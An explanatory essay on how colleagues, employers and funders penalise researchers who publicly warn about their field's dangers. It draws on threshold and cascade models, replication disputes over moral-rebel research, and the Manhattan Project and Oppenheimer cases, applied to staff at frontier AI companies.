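# How in-group sanctions shape whether AI researchers voice safety concerns publicly

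## How colleagues and employers punish a warning, and how silence spreads

An in-group sanction is a penalty that a group imposes on a member for something they said or did. Colleagues, managers, funders and professional peers can impose such penalties on scientists and engineers who publicly warn about their own field. Physicists faced this problem while building the first atomic bombs, as did biologists over genetic engineering, and staff at frontier AI companies (the firms that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) face it now. It also affects outsiders, who learn much of what they know about a new technology's dangers from the people who build it. Those people's silence is mildly reassuring if they see no danger, but worrying if they see one and fear the consequences of saying so.

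Suppose a researcher at one of these companies thinks the next model is too dangerous to build. The researcher has raised this in meetings, and the managers have decided to go ahead. The researcher can now publish an essay, sign an open letter, talk to a journalist, or say nothing. Researchers who speak publicly might lose their jobs. They might also face penalties that are harder to see, such as no longer being invited to planning meetings, having a colleague who worked on the model take the warning as an accusation, or having a future employer ask around about them. The researcher does not know how many teammates share the worry, because those who do face the same choice and are also saying nothing.

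### Sanctions from inside the group

Formal sanctions are official acts, such as dismissal, withdrawal of funding or a security clearance, and enforcement of a contract. Informal sanctions, such as shunning, ridicule, lost influence or fewer invitations, are harder to verify. A dismissal has a date and usually a document, although the employer may give another reason for it. Often the only evidence of a lost invitation is the word of the person who did not get it, who may be wrong about why. Histories of dissent therefore probably miss many informal sanctions, and they may also count some ordinary career disappointments as punishment.

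A politician who denounces a scientist, or a stranger who sends abuse, does real harm, but these attacks come from outside the group, and colleagues may defend the target. An in-group sanction comes from the people whose respect and cooperation the speaker needs to keep working, and who are often the only ones able to judge whether the warning is technically sound. The boundary can blur, but a government agency that pays for the research and also runs the programme under criticism counts as part of the group here, because it is the scientist's funder or employer.

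People break ranks when they state a concern about their own field or employer that the group has not endorsed. Whistleblowing is the narrower act of disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. Many whistleblowers report retaliation, but a researcher who publishes an opinion and reveals nothing secret may not face the same treatment.

### Leaving, speaking and hiding an opinion

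Dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave or try to change it by speaking up. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and the terms are now standard. He was most interested in how they interact. A credible threat to leave can make managers listen, but when leaving is easy, the organisation loses the members who would have complained most effectively. A researcher who resigns in order to speak uses both exit and voice, but gives up a place in internal discussions. The employer can no longer demote or dismiss the researcher, but others in the profession can still shun them. The employer may also keep some power over them if they have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract promising not to criticise a company.

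Some people go further and say things they do not believe. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. For example, a researcher who has doubts might tell a recruit, because a manager is listening, that the company has safety under control. Keeping quiet is a related but milder response.

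If enough people keep their doubts to themselves, the result is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately doubt something but each believes the others accept it. In a group of ten doubters, for example, each sees nine calm colleagues and concludes that no one else shares the doubt. This can happen even if no one has threatened anybody. A trustworthy anonymous poll could quickly end pluralistic ignorance, but it would not remove any penalty for speaking.

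### Thresholds

The number of people who speak up depends on more than how many are worried. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) modeled choices whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make the same choice. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before the perceived benefits of joining them begin to exceed the perceived costs. Granovetter's main example was a crowd of 100 people that might riot, but the model also applies to strikes, voting and leaving a dull lecture early.

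In a hypothetical group of ten researchers, each has a threshold, the number of others who must give a public warning before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with threshold 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. This is a cascade, a chain in which each person who speaks makes it easier for the next.

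If one person is slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the first researcher still speaks but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers has fallen from ten to one. A newspaper would report widespread dissent in the first laboratory and a lone dissenter in the second. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

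Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below x, and r(t) the share who have acted by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops where F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for a complete cascade: at every level L, from zero up to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have thresholds of L or lower. The altered group fails this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

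Small changes of circumstance work through the same arithmetic.

| Group of ten | Thresholds | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 |
| One person more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 1 |
| One person more cautious, but the first speaker counts as two | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 | 10 |
| One person more cautious, but a lower penalty cuts every threshold above 0 by one | 0, 1, 1, 2 … 8 | 10 |
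| Original, but a higher penalty raises every threshold by one | 1, 2, 3, 4 … 10 | 0 |

The double-counting row represents a senior signatory. Granovetter gave friends twice the weight of strangers. Someone who will join only when half of a crowd of 100 has joined stays out when 48 have. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are among the 48, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Respected scientists plausibly carry extra weight too, but it helps only if they speak early, because when people go by shares, a famous colleague who stays silent counts double against joining.

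An employer can silence a group without frightening everyone in it. If the employer dismisses the one person with threshold 0 in the original group before that person speaks, the other nine are still willing to follow, but nobody will start. Job security affects who is likely to speak first. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones, and a researcher who could easily find another job is in a similar position to a tenured teacher.

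An anonymous statement lowers the expected penalty, and with it the thresholds, for as long as nobody can trace it. But readers cannot tell a team leader from an intern, so a senior signatory no longer carries extra weight. A confidential pledge avoids part of this trade-off. Suppose the organisers of a letter collect names in secret and publish only once five people have signed. In the stalled group, the five people with thresholds of 4 or lower (0, 2, 2, 3 and 4) can all sign, knowing that at least four other names will appear beside theirs. Once the letter is published, the researcher with threshold 5 can follow.

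It is less clear how fragile real groups are. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly, 51 percent of them will stall with nobody or only one person acting, because the draw left out somebody near the bottom of the range. By that reasoning, two companies that hire from the same pool could differ sharply in how much their employees dissent publicly, through luck in hiring alone. Macy and Evtushenko found that this sensitivity depends on assuming that people are perfectly consistent. In their simulations of groups of 100, set at the point where outcomes are least predictable, only a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone. When they let people act slightly at random, with an average error rate of about 3 percent, the groups converged on full participation within about 25 rounds. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable even with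 this randomness. Public dissent may therefore depend more on exact membership in a small safety team than in a company of thousands.

That result may not fully apply to AI researchers, because the simulated people could join by mistake and later drop out, whereas a researcher who publishes a warning cannot easily take it back. Both papers also rely on calculation and simulation. Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter's article contained no empirical test, and nobody can know a colleague's threshold in advance. The model explains how silence and private worry can coexist, but it cannot show that they do in a given laboratory.

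### Why a group might turn on a dissenter

The threshold model assumes a penalty for speaking but doesn't explain it. Social psychologists have tried to explain why people punish someone for acting on values they share. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, proposed that people who went along with something questionable take another person's refusal as a reproach, and resent it because it threatens their good opinion of themselves. In their account, people who were never involved don't feel this threat and can admire the rebel.

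In the first of the paper's four studies, some participants made a speech against their own opinions and then rated another person, who had either complied with the same request or refused on principle. Other participants only did the rating. Participants who made the speech preferred the person who complied by 1.19 standard deviations, while those who only did the rating preferred the person who refused by 0.72. These figures come from Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the paper, and are based on 60 people divided among four conditions.

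The other studies used a detective game. Participants chose the likeliest burglar from three suspects, and the experimenters had written the descriptions so that they pointed to the one Black man. Participants then read a form, supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either picked the same man or refused to choose and called the task offensive. In the second study (49 participants), people who had played the game themselves preferred the obedient player, but the difference was not statistically significant (0.71 standard deviations, p = 0.10). In the third, with 117 men, the same preference was significant (0.61, p = 0.02), and the study traced the dislike of the player who refused to an expectation that he would look down on those who had obeyed. In the fourth, people who had first written about a quality or value important to them did not reject the player who refused.

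If this carried over to a company, the harshest reaction to a warning would come from colleagues who share the speaker's values and worked on the project anyway. The evidence for this is weaker than the original results suggest. A team repeated the fourth study online for the Reproducibility Project, an effort to rerun 100 psychology experiments. Reinhart (2017), *Resenting moral rebels*, reports that 20 people judged an obedient player, 28 a rebel, and 27 a rebel after the writing exercise. The overall test was not significant (p = 0.147). People rated the obedient player higher than the rebel by roughly half a standard deviation, but with so few participants this could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Monin objected that the replicators had replaced an eight-minute essay in the laboratory with a short online question. This objection has some force for the writing exercise, but much less for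 the basic dislike of rebels, which did not depend on the essay. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists a second attempt from 2023 and codes both as failures. Replication Index notes that the original p-values cluster just under the usual cut-off more closely than chance would normally allow, and concludes that the central hypothesis has yet to be demonstrated.

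Researchers have also tested whether people judge deviants in their own group more harshly than deviants in other groups. José Marques and colleagues reported this "black sheep effect" in 1988, when Belgian participants rated an unlikable Belgian below an equally unlikable North African. The usual explanation is that a bad member threatens the group's reputation, so the others push that person away. Textbooks present the finding as robust, but Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023), in *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, observed that many of the supporting experiments were tiny, including one with 37 people spread over four groups. They ran six larger experiments in France and the United States, in which participants judged brawling basketball fans, a homophobic student and a person who boasted of never changing their mind. Across 1,132 people, judgments of in-group and out-group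 deviants were nearly identical, differing by −0.01 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06).

The effect still appears in some experiments. Khosrowtaj, Teige-Mocigemba and Yzerbyt (2024), in *'(N)One of us but all of them!'*, preregistered experiments in which German participants judged a man accused of rape, who was either German or from a predominantly Muslim country. The effect appeared in the second and third experiments (283 and 703 people), where each participant read about both men, but not in the first (437 people), where each read about only one. It may therefore depend on participants being able to compare the two men directly.

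This dispute matters less than it first appears to for a researcher weighing a public warning. Black-sheep experiments compare a deviant insider with a deviant outsider, but the researcher needs to know whether an insider who speaks will fare worse than one who keeps quiet. Bonetto and colleagues take it as established that groups tend to punish deviance with rejection, ostracism and, most often, negative opinions. The deviants in these experiments are also brawlers, bigots and criminal suspects, rather than people giving warnings.

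Workplaces differ from the laboratory in other ways too. Participants rate, on paper, a stranger they will never meet, and they risk nothing by doing so. Colleagues have years of friendship or rivalry behind them, managers can end a career, and everyone's pay may depend on the project. Those differences could make real sanctions much harsher than a low rating, or could soften them, since it is harder to despise someone you know well. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe conflicting research on how colleagues receive a moral objector, some of which suggests that an objection can reaffirm the group's shared values and win approval. Something similar happened in AI when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Three of the company's safety researchers publicly backed the account, as Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the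 internet* (2026). According to the moral-rebel theory, people who had stayed at the company should have been among the first to resent it.

### When a warning spreads

Alarm can cascade as easily as silence, and the spread of a warning is poor evidence that it is right. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which people voice a perception, making it more familiar and therefore more plausible to the next person.

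Two motives drive the process. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a question adopt what others appear to believe, because those others may know more. This is rational, but it can lead a whole group to a false belief. In a reputational cascade, preference falsification spreads as people go along with a view to earn approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. The two cascades reinforce each other, because someone who repeats a view only to fit in looks to the next observer like one more person persuaded by the evidence.

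Kuran and Sunstein wrote mainly about public scares they judged excessive, such as the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. But they also held that such campaigns can do good by forcing debate on problems people had long left unspoken. They stressed that cascades can be confined to one subgroup or circle of activists, so the pressto keep quiet may fall on different opinions in different groups. A worried researcher may keep quiet on a product team where the reputable opinion is that the risks are under control, and a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated may keep quiet among safety researchers where the reputable opinion is that catastrophe is likely.

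Lichtenberg applied the idea to Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views within days. Mrinank Sharma had resigned from the same company seven months earlier with a similar warning, which reached about 1 million views in its first 48 hours. The difference in views partly reflects timing and audience, and it doesn't show which researcher had better grounds for the warning.

### Other reasons to say nothing

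Many researchers keep quiet because they disagree with the warning, and this explanation is often worth considering before fear of punishment. AI researchers differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is. Those who think the work is reckless may decline to join a frontier company or leave early, which would leave a staff less worried on average than the field as a whole. If disagreement explains the silence, an anonymous poll should find little hidden alarm, and former employees with no contract or friendships at stake should express views similar to those of current employees.

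Others may share the worry but think speaking up is useless. They may expect that a rival company would build the same model, that the government would not act, or that the story would be forgotten in two days. Such people can be expected to speak up when a powerful audience starts to listen, for example when a legislature holds hearings, even if the penalty has not changed. They may also sensibly wait for others to join them, even if they are not afraid, because a thousand signatures may achieve what one would not. A sudden wave of people speaking up is therefore weak evidence that they had been afraid. The evidence is stronger when the wave follows a visible drop in the penalty, such as an employer's promise not to enforce a contract.

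The remaining explanation for silence is the hardest to separate from fear. A researcher may judge that arguing with managers in private does more good than a public letter, and that resigning would hand the post to someone less careful. If this is the real reason, there should be evidence of the private arguments, such as memos, objections in meetings, or decisions that changed. But the belief also suits anyone with a well-paid job to protect, and the person who holds it may not know how much of it is judgement and how much is convenience. This motive also overlaps with fear, because colleagues and managers can take away a researcher's influence inside the company. A researcher who stays silent to keep that influence is responding, at least in part, to the threat of an informal sanction.

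## The atomic bomb scientists, 1944–1946

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, left its scientists no lawful way to object in public. The US Army ran it under General Leslie Groves, and anyone who revealed the work to outsiders risked prosecution. Scientists with doubts could leave, or they could send their arguments up through the laboratory heads and the Army. A few tried each option in 1944 and 1945, but neither changed how the United States used the bomb. Within three months of Hiroshima, many of these scientists were campaigning openly in Washington against a bill that the Army had helped to draft, and the bill never became law.

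### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in January 1944 with the British team. He worked on the bomb only because he feared Germany would build one first. At a dinner that March, he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of the year it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he was the only scientist who left the project for moral reasons.

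According to *Rotblat Account*, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier when James Chadwick, who led the British team, passed on Rotblat's request to leave. It accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, although Chadwick had given permission, but the agents had also invented conversations whose dates he could easily disprove. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve, and a box holding his research notes and letters disappeared on the way to New York.

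Nobody dismissed Rotblat, and he recalled a farewell party. The ban on giving his reason for leaving probably affected others more than it affected him. A resignation on principle might have encouraged colleagues who shared his doubts, but they heard only that he was worried about his wife. These details come from Rotblat's memory some forty years later.

Rotblat, the one scientist who left, also recalled why others who had feared a German bomb stayed on. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory worked, and these scientists meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives and put the question off until the war ended. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide.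 So even by his account, fear of punishment explains only part of the silence.

### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, told his staff about this, and some of them formed their own committee (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). The physicist James Franck chaired the seven-member committee, which included Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction and helped start the American programme.

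In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued mainly from the national interest. They warned that other countries knew the basic physics and could have bombs within ten years, and that the United States, with its industry and people packed into a few cities, would be an easy target. American safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was possible, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because rivals would race harder once they knew the weapon worked, and delaying the race would lengthen the American lead.

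Other scientists turned this down. The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel had four physicists: Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 16 June the panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it (Scientific Panel, 1945). The panel acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed about its use, but wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" (quoted in Gest, *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*). According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June.

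This looks like real disagreement among well-informed people. The panel had a point, since Franck's group had not worked out a demonstration in any detail, but no one else had either. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, observed that the project put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into finding out whether a demonstration could work.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard then drafted a petition to President Truman that made the moral case. The first version, dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, according to the archive note on *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, but Szilard rewrote it to win wider support. In the final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) accepted that the United States might use the bomb if it had published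 its surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

Szilard and 69 others in Chicago signed that version. Twenty of the 70 were research assistants or junior chemists and physicists. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed it. The other five had already reached much the same practical conclusion in a secret report, so they may have disliked the moral wording, thought a second appeal pointless, or been unwilling to bypass their superiors.

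The petition also went to other sites. Szilard (1945) reminded colleagues in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that people widely condemned Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. The physicist Eugene Wigner took a copy to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Gest, then a young chemist, was among at least 67 people who signed a local version calling for a demonstration of the bomb. Military authorities then stopped the petition from circulating there, and a colonel "bawled out" Wigner because the document hinted that the bomb was nearly ready. Gest counted about 152 signatures across all the versions in the National Archives.

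No signatures came from Los Alamos. Szilard had hoped that Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, would collect them there. Teller (1945) wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* that he had decided to do nothing, and that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He did not believe that any agreement could outlaw a single weapon. He thought the only hope was to make the public understand that another war would be fatal, and that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing" for that purpose. He added that scientists had no special right to decide how to use what they had built.

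Teller later gave a different account in an interview quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). He said that Oppenheimer had persuaded him that scientists had no business meddling in politics, and that he was ashamed of having given in. Gest found only that Oppenheimer dissuaded Teller, though some writers say he banned the petition from Los Alamos. Wellerstein found a copy of the letter in Oppenheimer's papers with a handwritten note from Teller, who believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, "at least in the main points".

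That note is consistent with either account, but Teller probably meant what he wrote in July 1945. He sent the director a copy of the letter, so he may have been writing what the director wanted to read. But he admitted in it that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, which is an odd thing to volunteer if he was trying to please, and he asked Szilard to show it to Franck and Wigner, who disagreed with him. His later version also came after he and Oppenheimer had fallen out over the hydrogen bomb, when he had more reason to share the blame.

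### A private poll in Chicago

In mid-July Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Chicago scientists. Section chiefs showed the options to each member of their group separately, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
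|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

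In the poll, 127 people privately favoured something short of immediate full use, while only 70 signed the petition. Some of the others may have been afraid to sign. But a person could favour a demonstration and still reject Szilard's moral argument, or think it improper to petition the president in wartime. The poll and the petition also covered different people, because the section chiefs chose whom to poll and Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory, where at least one signer worked. The poll does not measure opinion at Los Alamos.

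The most popular option was also ambiguous, since a "military demonstration" could mean a harmless explosion or an attack on a military target. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's Oak Ridge headquarters for Groves, took it to mean an attack. He added the first two rows and concluded that 61 percent favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. Adding the second and third rows instead gives 72 percent for a demonstration and another chance to surrender.

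Nichols put this interpretation in the letter he sent to Groves with the petition on 25 July. Szilard had given the petition to Compton, who passed it to Nichols, because his colleagues had pressed him to use official channels. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. Captain Gordon Arneson of the War Department wrote in a 1946 memorandum that the petition was not sent to the president because the proper authorities had already settled the question of the bomb's use, scientists had been able to speak through the Scientific Panel, and the president was abroad.

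Gest believes that Groves was deliberately shielding Truman, but the delay probably did not change the outcome. Gest thought the programme had too much momentum by then, and Szilard himself had not expected to stop the bombing but wanted the scientists to be on record as opposing it. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it classified as secret. An officer told Szilard this was probably because readers might infer there had been dissension in the project. The petition remained secret until 1958.

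### What the dissenters paid

Groves began looking for grounds to punish Szilard while the petition was still circulating. On 4 July he asked Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had said to him at a meeting in 1943. Dannen notes in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (1995) that Groves could have used any disclosure of secrets to bring charges under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". This hostility predated the petition. An online *Document list* of Manhattan Project papers includes a counter-intelligence report on Szilard from June 1943.

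The junior signers had less protection. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two undated Army lists that marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date when the person left the project. He inferred that officials used the lists for retaliation, but they could also have used them to decide whom to keep as the project shrank. According to the Nuclear Museum, few signers continued in weapons work after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, and others refused the work on principle. People who had objected to the bomb in 1945 were more likely to turn down such jobs anyway, so the small number who stayed doesn't reliably show how many were punished.

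Szilard gave up physics after the war and became a professor of biophysics at the University of Chicago, where he did notable work on bacteria. Gest describes the change of field as Szilard's own decision, though Groves's hostility would have made it hard to return to secret nuclear work. Szilard and Fermi received a joint patent on the nuclear reactor in 1955, and Szilard received the Atoms for Peace Award in 1959.

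There is much less evidence of punishment by peers. Senior physicists overruled Franck's group and Oppenheimer discouraged Teller, but these accounts don't mention fellow scientists shunning Franck, Szilard or Rotblat. The Army held the formal power to punish scientists.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

After Hiroshima, the War Department asked the scientists to exercise "the greatest possible reserve". They complied for about two months, according to *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, an undergraduate history thesis (Drueding, 2004). Then, on 3 October 1945, the administration sent Congress the May-Johnson bill. It would have created a commission to control atomic energy, but military officers could have held the commission's two most powerful posts. Researchers who broke its secrecy rules would have faced prison and fines of up to $100,000.

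Representative Andrew May, one of the bill's sponsors, allowed a single day of hearings, at which Groves spoke in favour. Szilard and others went to Washington to protest, and May added a second day, at which Szilard testified. Scientists had formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and by the end of October people from every major project laboratory had gathered to found a national federation, later the Federation of American Scientists. Their allies included the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

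The federation opposed its own profession's leaders as well as the Army. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings, and none joined the movement. Of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November, only six were 35 or older. The movement grew even though the absence of famous colleagues may have discouraged others from joining.

Speaking had become safer because the bomb's existence was no longer secret, the war was over, and many scientists were about to return to universities, beyond Groves's reach. That would fit the idea that fear had kept them quiet earlier, but much else had changed too. Congress was now considering a bill that scientists could hope to influence, and the bill threatened their own freedom to do research, which the bombing of Japan had not. Some had also always planned to wait. Rotblat's colleagues had said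 they would speak after the test or the war, and Teller had written that public debate should begin once the facts were out.

### Whether the scientists caused the law

Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill in late 1945. Senator Brien McMahon, whose special committee took advice from the physicist Edward Condon, introduced a replacement that December. Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of both peaceful and military nuclear technology. Groves had objected that the military's role was too small and that civilians would have custody of the weapons.

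The evidence that scientists helped to stop the first bill is fairly strong. TIME's *The Atomic Age*, written at the time, described a House committee "flooded with scientists' protests" as it began to rewrite the bill, and *The Manhattan Project* credits organised scientific opposition with slowing the bill down. But Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who wanted a joint committee of both houses to handle the subject, also held the bill up in the Senate with a parliamentary manoeuvre. The administration had also sent it to Congress without the usual review by the Bureau of the Budget, and one of Truman's own officials, John Snyder, criticised the bill for neglecting peaceful research. These obstacles might have delayed the bill without any protest, but they would have been less likely to produce a civilian commission.

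The standard history, Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), needs some caution as evidence because Smith had been an assistant editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that came out of the movement. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* cites her book in crediting the scientists with pushing the argument against military control, but adds that late changes to McMahon's bill defeated some of their aims. Senators added a military liaison committee, and the final Act included harsh penalties for revealing nuclear secrets, which had been one of the scientists' main complaints about the May-Johnson bill. The scientists seem to have had the most influence in blocking May-Johnson and less over the details of McMahon's bill.

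The scientists had less success with international control, which Drueding thinks was the goal they wanted most and the one they least understood how to pursue. A United Nations commission took up the question in 1946 and was deadlocked within a few years. Support from the American public could help persuade Congress, but it had little effect on foreign governments.

The Army's censors were still at work during the campaign. In early 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked to publish it in support of McMahon's bill. Wellerstein (2012) found in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that the censors demanded eight changes, some of them to purely political passages. They had also inked out a sentence in the original report that warned that other nations might come to see the United States as a new Germany.

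Open campaigning also hurt scientists later. From 1947, those who had been active in the movement had growing trouble getting security clearances, and a congressional committee spent years making accusations against Condon that it never proved. The movement punished its own members as well. In 1946 its public-education committee dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher. Drueding concludes from FBI files that the committee wanted to rid itself of any possible communist influence, though it denied this at the time. Oppenheimer had stayed out of the movement, but he still lost his clearance in 1954.

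## The hydrogen bomb dispute: Oppenheimer and Teller, 1949–1963

In June 1954 the US government barred Oppenheimer from its atomic secrets, after a case based partly on advice he had secretly given the government at its request. Many physicists then shunned Edward Teller, who had testified against him. Neither man had backed Szilard's petition in 1945. They fell out over the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a much larger fusion explosion in heavy hydrogen. Teller had wanted to build one since the war.

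### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency created in 1946, asked its General Advisory Committee (1949) whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden.

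None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme. They thought that an "imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked. A working design could be scaled up to any size that could be delivered, because the extra fuel was cheap. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they urged the Commission to study producing more bomb material and to step up work on battlefield atomic weapons.

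Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority annex saying that the United States should never produce the Super, which might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one, they argued, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a minority annex that condemned the weapon more harshly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made a softer proposal, that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They expected the United States could detect a foreign test even without inspectors. The whole committee asked the Commission to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy.

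A majority of the commissioners also opposed a crash programme, but Lewis Strauss, one of the two who wanted it, had allies in Congress and the military. Within three months of the advice, on 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the United States tested it in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a comparable weapon in 1955, although most of the advisers had doubted that it would have one within a decade. That error weakens the majority's case more than the minority's, because nobody tried the pledge the minority had proposed.

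### The charges

Strauss became chairman of the Commission in 1953. That November William Borden, a former congressional staff member, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945, was now the Commission's general manager. He suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and listed the allegations in a letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953).

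Most of the allegations against Oppenheimer concerned left-wing groups and Communist friends and relatives from before 1943. The most serious concerned his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had approached him in the winter of 1942–43 about passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but waited months to report the approach, gave security officers a false account of it, and withheld Chevalier's name until General Groves ordered him to give it.

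In one long paragraph on the hydrogen bomb, Nichols alleged that Oppenheimer had opposed it on moral, political and technical grounds and kept opposing it after Truman's decision. He also alleged that Oppenheimer had sent the committee's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it. Nichols charged that Oppenheimer had called the bomb infeasible, yet he also quoted the committee's estimate that there was a better than even chance of building it.

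The Commission could more easily have stopped taking Oppenheimer's advice by letting his consultant's contract expire on 30 June 1954. According to an official statement quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, this was impractical because Los Alamos was still sending him its reports and other scientists might go on consulting him. The Commission issued its final ruling one day before the contract expired.

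### The votes and the reasons

A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a university president, heard the case in April and May 1954. All three members found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but Gray and the industrialist Thomas Morgan voted against restoring his clearance. Papers Past's *Dr. Oppenheimer Suspended*, a press report from the time, lists their four grounds: disregard for security rules, susceptibility to influence, "disturbing" conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme, and lack of candour in testimony. Ward Evans, the only scientist on the board, dissented. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, Evans's draft dissent was so weak that Gray had Roger Robb, the lawyer presenting the case against Oppenheimer, rewrite it.

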